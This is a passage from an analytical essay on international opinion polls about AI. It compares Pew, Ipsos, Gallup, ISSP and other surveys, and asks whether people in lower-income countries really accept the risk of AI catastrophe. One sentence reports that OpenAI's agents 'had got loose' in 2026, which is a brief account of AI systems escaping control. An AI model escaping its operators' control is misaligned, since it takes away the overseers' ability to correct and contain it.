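The pattern reverses when researchers compare individuals, which is a harder problem for Gillespie's explanation. Melbourne Business School reports that people with higher incomes and university degrees trust and accept AI more than people without them. If need produced enthusiasm, poorer people should be the keenest. The explanation can survive if enthusiasm depends on opportunity. A Nigerian graduate with a laptop may have more to gain from AI than a British graduate whose career is already secure,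 while a Nigerian labourer without a reliable connection may gain little for now. But then the enthusiasm comes mainly from people who are well placed to use AI, and the picture of a desperate family fits them less well. In the study's statistical model, confidence in safeguards and in the organisations that develop and use AI influenced trust more strongly than benefits did, and confidence in technology companies is higher in emerging economies.

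#### Doctors and teachers

A more specific version of this idea is that AI fills gaps where professionals are scarce. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that it could improve healthcare in places with few medical staff. This makes sense, but they don't test whether it explains people's attitudes.

The Google poll can be used for a rough test of whether shortages of doctors or teachers explain the optimism gap, because respondents rated AI's current impact on several areas of life. If a shortage of doctors explains the gap, the gap should be especially wide for medicine, and if a shortage of teachers does, it should be especially wide for learning.

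| Share seeing a major positive impact on | Nigeria | Mexico | South Africa | Brazil | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way we learn | 78% | 51% | 58% | 44% | 44% | 19% |
| The way we identify and treat diseases | 55% | 40% | 36% | 34% | 34% | 18% |

Nigerians were ahead of Americans by 59 points on learning but only 37 on disease. The disease gap was also smaller than the gaps for work, communication, everyday tasks, decisions, security, innovation and access to information. The same is true of Mexico, South Africa and Brazil, and in India disease tied for the smallest gap. So a shortage of teachers explains the gaps reasonably well, at least in Nigeria, but a shortage of doctors explains them poorly.

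This isn't a decisive test. The question was about what AI is doing now, and someone who has never encountered AI in a clinic may still have high hopes for it. People who answer polls online may also have better access to doctors than their neighbours. But other results support the same conclusion. Healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, including many with plenty of doctors. Ipsos (2026) reports that majorities in the Google poll were excited about AI as a personal tutor and in medical diagnosis. Medical AI seems to be popular nearly everywhere, so it is unlikely to explain why countries differ.

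#### Youth, growth and the wish for change

Age can't fully explain why attitudes to AI differ between emerging and advanced economies. Nigeria and India have young populations, and younger people trust AI more, but Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences remained after they controlled for age and education. A young graduate in an emerging economy tends to be more favourable than a young graduate in an advanced one. Comparing countries also weakens the age explanation, since the median person in China or Thailand is slightly older than the median American, and South Korea's population is older still. Living in a young society might still make people of every age more open to technology, which controlling for the respondent's own age would not reveal.

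Recent economic growth may also help explain acceptance of AI. People who have watched new technology arrive along with better housing and higher wages might expect the next technology to bring more of the same. China, India and Indonesia fit this pattern, as does Japan, which is less keen on AI after three decades of slow growth. Nigeria doesn't fit, because its income per person has fallen since the middle of the 2010s and yet it comes top in one poll after another. Nor does the United States, whose economy has outgrown those of most other rich countries while its people are among the gloomiest about AI. In polls, many people in keen countries expect AI to bring growth, but this expectation may just be part of their optimism about AI and not a cause of it.

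Ipsos has suggested that people in these countries want to change the status quo and see AI as a way to do it. This would explain the hope in Nigeria better than past growth does. But plenty of French and American voters are also dissatisfied with the status quo, and they don't expect AI to improve it. The explanation needs at least one more factor, such as a belief that change will favour people like oneself. The country figures alone can't test this explanation, but a pollster could check whether dissatisfied people within each country are keener on AI than satisfied ones.

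### From optimism to acceptance

None of these doubts about causes makes the optimism disappear. People in many non-developer countries say they like AI, and they say so in several polls with different questions. This is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who speaks of their refusal as a known fact. The ambitious conclusion requires more:

1. Most people in the non-developer countries think that AI does more good than harm.
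2. People who think so would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe in return for the benefits.
3. Therefore, most of the non-developer majority would accept the risk.

The polls support the first premise for some large countries, including India and Indonesia, but less clearly for the majority as a whole. They don't test the second premise. A woman in Jakarta who agrees that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks may be weighing help with her accounts against scams and lost jobs. She may never have heard the claim that AI might kill everyone, in which case her answer doesn't account for that possibility. If she has heard it and thinks it absurd, she has accepted a risk she believes is zero. Either way, she hasn't said what she would do about a risk of one in a hundred.

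A person in a lower-income or Asian country who expects AI to transform her children's prospects might consider the estimated risk of catastrophe and still want the technology to go ahead. But her support may come with conditions. Clear majorities in all 47 countries of the Melbourne study, including the most enthusiastic, wanted international laws to regulate AI. This suggests that many people who welcome the technology assume somebody will keep it under control, and a catastrophe would mean that this control had failed.

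Supporters of the ambitious conclusion would have to show that people who like AI would still want it after learning the odds. The parents in the taxi knew they were taking a risk when they told the driver to jump, because they could see the gap in the bridge.

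## The case that the polls show no settled view

In early 2025, 49% of Kenyan adults told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read nothing at all about AI. These people can hardly have weighed AI's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe. Those who think the existing polls can't settle the original claim doubt that most people in non-developer countries have a settled opinion about the risk, and they see these Kenyans as an extreme case of that.

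The stronger version of this argument is that many respondents have no opinion about AI and make up their answers during the interview. If so, some of the optimism gap may not be real. The weaker version is that respondents know what they think of chatbots but have never considered a catastrophe. The weaker version is enough to leave the original claim undecided, and it could be true even in Sweden, where 91% of adults had heard of AI.

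### How much people have heard

Pew's interviewers told people that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how much they had heard or read about it. The table gives the answers for 12 of the 25 countries Poushter and colleagues cover. The last column comes from the next question, a forced choice between concern and excitement.

| Country | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | No answer on concern or excitement |
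|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 1% |
| France | 52% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Germany | 51% | 45% | 4% | 1% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 1% |
| South Africa | 30% | 31% | 34% | 10% |
| Brazil | 22% | 47% | 30% | 5% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% |
| Mexico | 19% | 53% | 27% | 6% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 36% | 43% | 5% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 26% |
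| Kenya | 12% | 36% | 49% | 10% |

In India and Kenya, fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. (The first three figures for India add up to 81% because 19% of Indians didn't answer the awareness question either.) Across the 25 countries, the share who had heard a lot correlates very strongly with gross domestic product per person (0.81).

South Korea is an exception. It is a rich country, but a smaller share of people there had heard a lot about AI than in South Africa, largely because few older Koreans had. The share was 52% among Koreans under 35 and 6% among those aged 50 and over. Younger Indians had also heard more than older ones, but only 19% of Indians under 35 had heard a lot, about the same as Greeks aged 50 and over (20%).

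These figures measure how much people have heard about AI, and Pew didn't test what they knew. Someone who has seen many advertisements for AI features on phones can truthfully say they have heard a lot.

The figures are also nearly two years old. Lippert reports that awareness had grown by Pew's 2026 survey, so Indians and Kenyans have probably heard more about AI by now. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the 37 countries in Gallup's 2026 poll, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 most expected it to be good for their country. But people who hadn't heard of AI didn't answer these questions. If half the adults in a country have heard of AI and 60% of those are hopeful, only 30% of all adults are hopeful. The half who haven't heard of it can't be counted as supporters or opponents.

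### People who gave no answer

In India, the three answers on concern and excitement add up to 74%, so about a quarter of adults chose none of them. About a fifth chose none in Nigeria and Turkey, as did 16% in Israel and 10% in Kenya and South Africa. In the other 19 countries, the share was 6% or less.

Face-to-face interviewing may partly explain the missing answers, since Pew used it in all six countries that had many of them. But Pew also used it in Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, where nearly everyone answered, so other factors must matter too.

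Because Pew calculates its percentages from all respondents, missing answers make a country look less worried and less excited. Only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, one of the lowest shares in the survey. If everyone in India who gave no answer had been mainly concerned, the share would have been 45%, the same as in Canada. If they had all been mainly excited, India would have been by far the most excited country. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range between them is a fair measure of how much the poll leaves unknown.

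There is some reason to think the people who didn't answer would lean towards concern. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) note in *Concern and excitement about AI* that older people, less educated people and people who are online less often were less likely to answer in several countries. Among those who did answer, the same groups tended to be more worried. If this applies to India, Indians may be somewhat more concerned about AI than the published figure suggests. But the people who didn't answer may not have formed a view, so it's odd to say they lean towards one.

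Some people in richer countries also lack opinions, especially on harder questions. Only 2% of Hungarians gave no answer in 2025 when Pew asked how AI made them feel. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026) reports that more than a quarter were unsure when Pew asked in 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected fewer jobs, 17% expected little change and 6% expected more. Nine in ten Hungarians had already heard of AI by 2025, so their difficulty was with the forecast. The probability of human extinction is much harder to forecast than the effect on jobs.

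### Answers without opinions

Survey results show how many people declined to answer, but the American political scientist Philip Converse was more troubled by people who have no opinion and answer anyway. In a 1964 essay, he examined surveys in which the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical political issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

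Suppose that a share $s$ of people hold a firm opinion and always repeat it, while everyone else flips a coin each time. The share who give the same answer twice is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

and if this equals 0.65, $s$ is 0.3. On this simple model, only three people in ten had a real opinion.

Converse tested whether the others had instead changed their minds for good reasons. If people gradually change their minds, their answers from four years apart should match less well than their answers from two years apart. On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they matched about equally well. Random answering would produce the same pattern, and Converse called such answers "non-attitudes".

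Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, disputed this interpretation in 1975, arguing that much of the instability comes from vague questions. A person with a stable view may still hesitate between two answers that fit it badly. In an AI poll, a Nigerian who loves translation software and fears deepfakes could reasonably answer "more excited" in March and "more concerned" in April.

Nobody can apply Converse's test to the main international polls on AI, because the pollsters interview mostly new people in each round. However, Pew's figures show that many people answered without having heard anything about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it, but only 10% did not say how it made them feel. Even if all of that 10% had heard nothing, 39% of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI and still said how they felt about it. The same subtraction gives at least 38% in Indonesia and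 25% in Brazil.

The interviewer had just given these people a definition, so they may have been giving an honest first reaction to the idea of machines learning human tasks rather than answering at random. But a first reaction is a poor guide to what someone will think after a month of news about AI.

Other answers are probably sincere but about something other than AI. In India, 89% of adults said they had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, although only 46% told Pew they had heard anything about AI. At least 43% therefore expressed this trust without saying they had heard of AI. Most of them were presumably expressing confidence in India. Similarly, Poushter and colleagues found that people who liked the European Union, the United States or China were more likely to trust that power to regulate AI.

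The stronger version of the argument is therefore fairly convincing for Kenya, Indonesia and India in 2025, at least for the large share of each population that had heard nothing about AI. It is much less convincing for South Korea or Mexico, where most people had heard something and nearly everyone answered.

### What happens when people learn more

Researchers can test more directly whether opinions are settled by giving people information and asking them again. In a Deliberative Poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a sample of the public and then give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news.

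*Deliberating AI in India*, by Serban, describes a national Deliberative Poll in India that began with a survey of 1,068 people. The treatment and control groups had 570 participants in total, and 271 people completed the survey after deliberating. Some opinions shifted noticeably.

Before the discussions, participants were highly excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. People who answered at random would not distinguish between uses in this way, so this is some evidence against the stronger version of this case. But people who agree to spend hours discussing AI are probably more interested in it than most people.

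Other events have used the same method on related subjects. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. The lab later ran a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, at which members of the public in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

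These projects show that AI policy is not too technical for ordinary people in India and Brazil to discuss in detail. They provide much less evidence about views on catastrophic risk, because participants were considering how companies should design chatbots and agents, or how a state should regulate algorithms. A participant could form a well-informed opinion on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations and still have no opinion on whether anybody should build superintelligence.

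Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, reported three experiments in 2025 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. If a few headlines can raise concern among people who have heard a great deal about AI, opinion on the subject is probably not very firm anywhere. But participants still worried much more about immediate harms, and they read headlines rather than considering the arguments on both sides.

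News events may work the same way on a larger scale. Horváth points out that Pew finished its 2026 interviews in mid-May, before people learned that OpenAI's agents had got loose, and thinks this incident and the warnings that followed made worry about AI much more prominent in public debate.

### Informed people and informed countries

There are two ways to predict what Indians would think if they knew more about AI by looking at people who have already heard a lot about it, and the two methods give opposite predictions.

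One way to estimate how views would change as people learn about AI is to compare people within a country. In many of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, mainly excited people made up a larger share of those who had heard a lot about AI than of those who had heard less. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This suggests that Indians would become more excited about AI as they learned more.

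People in the United States, Australia and Italy have heard much more about AI than people in India and Nigeria, and are more worried about it. This comparison suggests that Indians would become more worried if they heard more about AI.

Both patterns can exist at once. In a hypothetical country, 20% of people are well informed. Of these, 20% are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. In a second hypothetical country, 80% are well informed, and the shares are 40% and 50%. In each country, the informed are less worried than everyone else, but the better-informed country is more worried overall (42%, compared with 28%). If the first country became as well informed as the second, concern would fall to 22% based on the pattern within it, but rise to 42% based on the comparison between countries.

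The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it is only about 0.36. Leaving out people who gave no answer lowers it to about 0.23. With so few countries, either figure could easily be due to chance. Japan and Germany were among the best informed and were less worried than most, while Brazilians had heard little and were nearly as worried as Americans. Rich and poor countries also differ in jobs, media and much else besides how much people have heard about AI.

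The comparison within countries has a similar problem, because the people who have heard a lot about AI are not typical. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about it, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Only 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of the older group. Information may reassure people, or young Greeks may read about AI because they already like new technology, in which case giving older people the same information might not make them less concerned.

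Something similar happened with nanotechnology. Polls in the 2000s found that the few Americans familiar with it mostly thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and some observers expected support to grow as more people learned about it. In an experiment published in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by giving people balanced information about the risks and benefits. The participants divided according to their cultural values, some becoming more positive and others more negative, and did not become more favourable as a group. There is no particular reason to expect exactly this in India, but the experiment shows that the views of people already familiar with a technology can be a poor guide to the views of those who learn about it later.

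### Whether people need to know much

Those who predict refusal or acceptance can object that this sets too high a standard. People routinely make decisions about technical risks they don't understand in detail. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Most voters probably knew little about reactor physics, but 50.5% voted against, and the plant never opened.

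India has consulted its public in a similar way. In early 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held seven public hearings on whether to allow a genetically modified aubergine, which the regulator had already approved. About 8,000 people took part, including many farmers, and Ramesh then imposed a moratorium. Some scientists complained that the decision put public feeling above the evidence. But a farmer can have a reasonable view on who should control seeds, or on how much uncertainty to tolerate in food, without understanding gene insertion.

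Likewise, a person deciding whether to accept the risk of AI catastrophe needs some idea of how likely it is, what she could gain and how far experts disagree. She doesn't need to know how a language model works. That knowledge doesn't settle the probability either, since AI researchers disagree about it enormously.

These examples support asking people, but they do little to show that the existing polls record settled views. Austrians voted after a long public campaign, and the Indian hearings let farmers and scientists argue with each other. Pew's Kenyan respondents, by contrast, had a one-sentence definition of AI and a few seconds to answer.

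People who know little about AI still have a right to be asked about its risks, just as a surgeon has to explain an operation to a patient who has never heard of it. If many Kenyans have no opinion about AI, neither campaigners nor AI companies can claim to know whether Kenyans accept the risk. But the companies are imposing that risk, and if doing so requires permission, a public that has never considered the question hasn't given it.

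## How far the optimism gap depends on samples and question wording

Poll results differ widely even among people who give an opinion. Ipsos found that 79% of Indians were excited by AI products, while Pew found that 16% were mainly excited about AI in daily life. Choosing one figure over the other can make the optimism gap look enormous or trivial.

The table compares the two polls for three countries. In 2026, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether such products make them nervous. The Pew figures, from Poushter and colleagues, come from one forced-choice question asked in 2025.

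| Poll and answer | India | Indonesia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me excited | 79% | 76% | 33% |
| Ipsos 2026: AI products make me nervous | 63% | 43% | 64% |
| Pew 2025: more excited than concerned | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Pew 2025: equally concerned and excited | 39% | 49% | 38% |
| Pew 2025: more concerned than excited | 19% | 32% | 50% |

India leads the United States on excitement about AI by 46 points in the Ipsos poll but by only 6 in Pew's. Indians and Americans are within a point of each other on nervousness in the Ipsos poll, but 31 points apart on concern in Pew's. Both polls therefore show a large gap between the two countries, mostly in excitement in the Ipsos poll and mostly in concern in Pew's.

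A fairer comparison uses both answers, subtracting worry from excitement. This gives India a balance of +16 in the Ipsos poll and −3 in Pew's, and the United States −31 and −40. India's lead over the United States is therefore 47 points in the Ipsos poll and 37 in Pew's, a much smaller change than when only one answer is used. Indonesia's lead over the United States falls from 64 points to 22, and Indonesia drops from well ahead of India to well behind it.

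Even these balances aren't strictly comparable, because few people in any country choose a demanding answer such as "more excited than concerned", which makes the differences between countries look smaller. A rough correction is to assume that feelings about AI follow a bell curve in each country and work out how far apart the curves must be to produce the percentages. Averaged over the excited and worried answers, and leaving out people who gave Pew no answer, India's lead over the United States is about 0.6 standard deviations in both polls. Indonesia's lead falls from about 0.8 in one poll to 0.3 in the other. India's lead therefore looks fairly consistent, but more than half of Indonesia's depends on who conducts the poll and how.

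The polls also come from different years. This hardly matters in the United States, because Pew Research Center (2026) repeated its question in June 2026 and found 9% mainly excited and 52% mainly concerned. Indian opinion has been less steady, but it would have had to change extraordinarily fast for timing alone to explain the difference between 16% and 79%.

### Who ends up in the sample

Ipsos says that its samples in India, China, Indonesia, Brazil and several other countries are more urban, better educated or more affluent than the population. Its samples in the United States or Germany, where nearly everyone is online, are much more representative. This difference is a serious problem for comparisons between countries. If every sample overrepresented enthusiasts by the same amount, each country's figure would be too high, but the gap between countries would be about right.

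The samples' lean towards educated city-dwellers probably raises measured excitement about AI, because people who are less educated, older or less often online tend to be more worried about it. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey found that less educated people were more worried in about half of its 25 countries, and older people were more worried in 18. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

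Just over a third of Indians live in towns and cities. Suppose the Ipsos figure of 79% is right for 35% of the population, which is generous to Ipsos, since its sample leaves out the urban poor. If half of all other Indians were excited, the national figure would be 60%. It would fall to the American figure of 33% only if about 8% of the others were excited. The sample could therefore easily account for about 20 points of India's 46-point lead, but it could account for the whole lead only if almost nobody outside the group that Ipsos reaches were excited.

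Early in 2025, a large share of Indians had heard nothing about AI. People who have never heard of AI are neither excited nor nervous about products that use it, so including more of them in the sample would lower the figures for both excitement and nervousness. India would then look indifferent rather than similar to the United States.

The direction of the error also depends on the question. Pew asked in 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in many middle-income countries, richer and more educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer people were more often unsure. An online panel that over-represented graduates would make those countries look more pessimistic about jobs, even if it also made them look more excited about AI.

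The presence of an interviewer is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two polls. Politeness to Pew's face-to-face interviewers in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya should have made its figures there more optimistic, yet they are far less optimistic than those of Ipsos. The two polls' methods also differ less in India than they seem to. In its 2024 round, Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face and the rest online. If it still does this, the two Indian samples differ mainly in where people live and how well off they are.

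### Yes-saying and the middle answer

An old Pew experiment shows how much an agree-disagree item can inflate support. When Americans were asked whether they agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55% agreed. When the question offered diplomacy as the alternative, only 33% chose military strength. Some people had agreed with the first version because it gave them no other position to choose.

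We can check for something similar in AI polls with the two Ipsos items, since a person who agrees with everything will say they are both excited and nervous. In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both. In Indonesia at least 19% must have. In the United States the shares add up to 97%, so possibly nobody agreed with both.

These people needn't be yes-sayers. In Pew's poll 39% of Indians said they were equally concerned and excited, and anyone with mixed feelings can honestly agree with both of the Ipsos statements. But suppose the worst. Let $a$ be the share of people who agree with any statement, and $e$ the share of everyone else who are really excited. The share who agree that they are excited is then

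$$E = a + (1-a)\,e$$

In India $E$ is 0.79, and $a$ can be at most 0.63, because only 63% agreed that they were nervous. At that limit $e$ is 0.43, so even if 63% of the Indian sample agreed with every statement and no Americans did, 43% of the remaining Indians would be excited, compared with 33% of Americans. The same calculation for Indonesia gives 58%. On this simple model, acquiescence could explain much of the lead in excitement but not all of it.

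The true effect is probably much smaller than this limit. In the forced-choice Ipsos poll for Google, which also drew on urban and better-off Indians, 69% of Indians and 33% of Americans leaned towards excitement. India's lead was therefore 36 points, compared with 46 on the agree-disagree item. The subject of the question changed too, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure acquiescence alone, but it suggests that acquiescence is not the main reason Ipsos and Pew differ.

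Pew's middle answer, feeling equally excited and concerned, matters more. It was chosen by 39% of Indians and 38% of Americans, including many who would have leaned one way in the Google poll. Indians who lean only slightly towards excitement, for example, count as excited in the Google poll but fall into Pew's middle group. Another 26% of Indians gave Pew no answer. Among Indians who did answer, 22% were mainly excited, 53% felt both equally and 26% were mainly concerned, compared with 10%, 39% and 51% of Americans who answered.

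People in some countries also choose the middle of a scale more often than people in others. A 1995 study by Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often, and the Americans chose the extremes more often, although the differences were modest. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea (61%) and Japan (55%) had the largest shares of people who were equally concerned and excited about AI. Some of this may reflect a habit of choosing the middle option, but Germany came third, with 53%, so a large middle group is not unique to East Asia.

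A tendency to choose extreme answers distorts the Ipsos percentages less, because Ipsos adds strong and mild agreement together. An Indian who always chooses the strongest option and a Swede who never does count equally if both agree. The tendency would matter more if a pollster compared average scores or only the "strongly agree" shares.

### Translation and different standards

"Excited" is an awkward word to use in an international comparison because it is hard to translate. The usual German dictionary equivalent, *aufgeregt*, can mean excited or nervous, which makes it unsuitable for a question that contrasts the two. A translator would normally choose a word closer to "enthusiastic", but then Germans are answering a slightly different question from Americans. Translators face similar choices in Hindi, Yoruba and Indonesian, and a small difference in the strength of a word can change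 the responses of many people who are nearly undecided between two answers.

The language of a questionnaire can change how people use its rating scales. In a 2006 study of students in 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that English-language questionnaires produced more middle answers, while those in the students' own languages produced more extreme ones. Students in Spanish-speaking countries were also more likely to agree than most, and Japanese and Chinese students tended to give less extreme answers. This makes it harder to attribute all of Asia's enthusiasm for AI to answering habits, since Japan and China are two of the best-studied Asian countries.

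YouGov, a British polling firm, offered people in 17 markets a wider choice of words for their feelings about AI's growing role in everyday life. Across all markets, 22% said they were cautious, 17% concerned, 16% optimistic and 7% excited. Indonesians were the most likely to say "cautious", at 34%, just ahead of Poles, whereas Ipsos found 76% of Indonesians excited. "Concerned" was most common in France, the United States and Britain, at about a quarter in each, so Indonesians still sounded less worried than most Westerners.

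Even with a perfect translation, people can understand a word in the same way and still apply different standards to it. Researchers can correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show differences in standards.

In a 2004 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, Chinese respondents claimed to have more say in their government than Mexican respondents did. But about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of an invented man who could not vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of invented characters like him, the order of the two countries reversed.

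The big AI survey series don't appear to use vignettes, though they would be easy to write. A pollster could describe a clerk who uses a chatbot daily but fears losing her job to it, and ask how excited and how worried she is. If Indians called the clerk very excited and Canadians called her slightly excited, part of the gap between the two countries would come from different standards for what counts as excited. Until somebody tries this, nobody knows whether adjusting for those standards would narrow the gap or widen it, or by how much.

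### Two surveys of 37 countries

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew published seemingly conflicting results within a week of each other, each from 37 countries. In Gallup's survey, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 countries. In Pew's, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 37%, and 41% felt both equally.

Excitement was ahead of concern in at most five of the countries Pew surveyed, while positive feelings were ahead in 34 of Gallup's. TechSpot names only Israel among Pew's countries. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary, also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. The lists probably differ because only one includes leads too small to be statistically reliable.

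| | Gallup | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes or no to each of several feelings | One choice, with a middle answer |
| Who answers | Adults who have heard of AI | All adults |
| What the question is about | AI, explained through common uses and named tools | The increased use of AI in daily life |

One of Gallup's test interviews shows why the question format matters. Lau and Nugroho describe a South African man who proudly called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee. He was also uneasy about jobs in his country and said, "This thing is gonna kill us", because it knows people's weaknesses. Gallup's final format would have let him say yes to both positive and negative feelings, while Pew's would have made him weigh them against each other or choose the middle.

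People who report both positive and negative feelings about AI can't account for the whole disagreement between Gallup and Pew. Each such person adds one to both the positive and negative totals, so the difference between the totals doesn't change. Something else must explain why the two pollsters disagree about which total is larger.

One of several possible explanations for the difference between Gallup's and Pew's results is that many people with both positive and negative feelings about AI lean towards concern when they have to choose. For example, in an imaginary country of 100 adults, 30 have only positive feelings about AI, 20 have only negative ones, 30 have both, and 20 have never heard of it. Gallup would count 60 people with positive feelings and 50 with negative ones. If half of those with both kinds of feeling told Pew they were more concerned, and so did half of those who had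 never heard of AI, Pew would find 45 concerned and 30 excited, the opposite of Gallup's result, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Pew's question is also about more AI in daily life, which can lead people to think of something that is happening to them. Gallup's definition mentions writing text, making images and answering questions, which people choose to do. The list of feelings may also matter, since adding another positive feeling to a set of yes/no questions gives people another chance to report one.

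Finally, Gallup and Pew cover different sets of countries. Gallup's senior scientist told Gault that he had not yet seen results from France and Germany, both of which Pew includes. Since worry tends to be higher in the West, Gallup's count of 34 could look less one-sided once results from more of Europe are in.

For the optimism gap, the order of countries matters more than whether the average feeling is positive, and the two surveys are much closer on that order. Gallup found that negative feelings outweighed positive ones in the United States, and that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry. Pew titled one chapter of its report "Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries", according to the contents list in Lippert. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that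 people in richer countries also generally worried more that AI would widen economic inequality.

Pew researcher Moira Fagan links these worries to exposure, because people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and those who have heard more are more likely to expect job losses. Gallup, by contrast, found that positive feelings generally rose with use of AI, both among individuals and among countries, with the United States a clear exception. Hearing about AI may well make people more worried while using it makes them more positive, but neither survey can show this because each recorded habits and opinions at the same time.

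Negative feelings about AI also outweighed positive ones in two non-Western places, Egypt and Palestine, so Gallup's data don't quite support its scientist's statement that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". He suggested that living with a lot of stress may affect how people answer a question about AI, and added that Gallup can't separate that stress from feelings about AI itself. If he is right, answers from cheerful countries have the same problem in reverse, and part of Nigeria's enthusiasm for AI could be enthusiasm for the future in general. A pollster could test this by asking the same people about another new technology and checking whether the gap for AI was any larger.

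Pew supplies another exception. In its 2026 survey, 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same as the share of Americans.

### Jobs, cars and surgery

Questions about particular uses of AI make the ranking of countries even less stable. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the ISSP's questions on digital technology. About 60% were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. On a comfort scale from 0 to 10, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with having a robot operate on them.

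The Philippines was the most worried country on all three measures. On jobs, 82% of Filipinos were worried, compared with 68% of Americans and 43% of Finns. If the optimism gap were a general rule, a lower-income Asian country should be among the least worried.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing or choosing high answers, is a poor explanation for this result. It would make respondents seem very worried about jobs, but also very comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgeons, because high scores on those scales mean comfort. Filipinos were the most uncomfortable with both.

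Wording can still change what a poll appears to show about Filipinos. In Pew's 2026 survey, Filipinos most often said they weren't sure how AI would affect the number of jobs. The ISSP asked how worried people were that AI would take many jobs, and people can worry about job losses without being sure they will happen. A journalist who had only the Pew figures might report that Filipinos have no firm view on AI and jobs, while one who had only the ISSP figures might report that they are the most frightened people in the survey.

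South Korea shows a similar contrast between general feelings and expected consequences. In 2025, only 16% of South Koreans told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, the lowest share of the 25 countries surveyed. In the ISSP data, they were also among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. But in 2026, 76% told Pew they expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, tied with Australia for the highest share.

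Bautista and colleagues also estimated that about 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes lies between countries. The rest lies between people in the same country, so knowing that someone is Indian or Canadian doesn't help much in predicting whether that person worries about AI.

It would be a mistake to conclude that countries hardly differ. The percentage is an intraclass correlation, and for this kind of statistical model the usual formula is

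$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between countries, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being worried), and $\pi^2/3$ represents the variation between individuals. An intraclass correlation of 6% makes $\sigma$ about 0.46. If 60% of people are worried in an average country, then 70% are worried in a country one standard deviation above it and 49% in one that is as far below. A gap of 21 points between countries is quite compatible with a "country effect" of 6%. The 39 points between the Philippines and Finland come from the same data.

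The ISSP figures are also limited evidence on the optimism gap. Only three of the 29 countries (India, the Philippines and South Africa) are clearly not rich, and a wider range of countries might differ more. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some national teams probably interviewed people who had barely heard of chatbots while others interviewed regular users.

### The gap between income groups

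Pew's 2025 survey is the best test of how much of the gap is related to income, because it used probability samples and the same forced-choice question in every country. Separate medians for the 16 high-income and nine middle-income countries, calculated from Poushter and colleagues' data, differ surprisingly little.

| Median share of adults | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
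| More concerned than excited | 36% | 31% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 41% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 16% |

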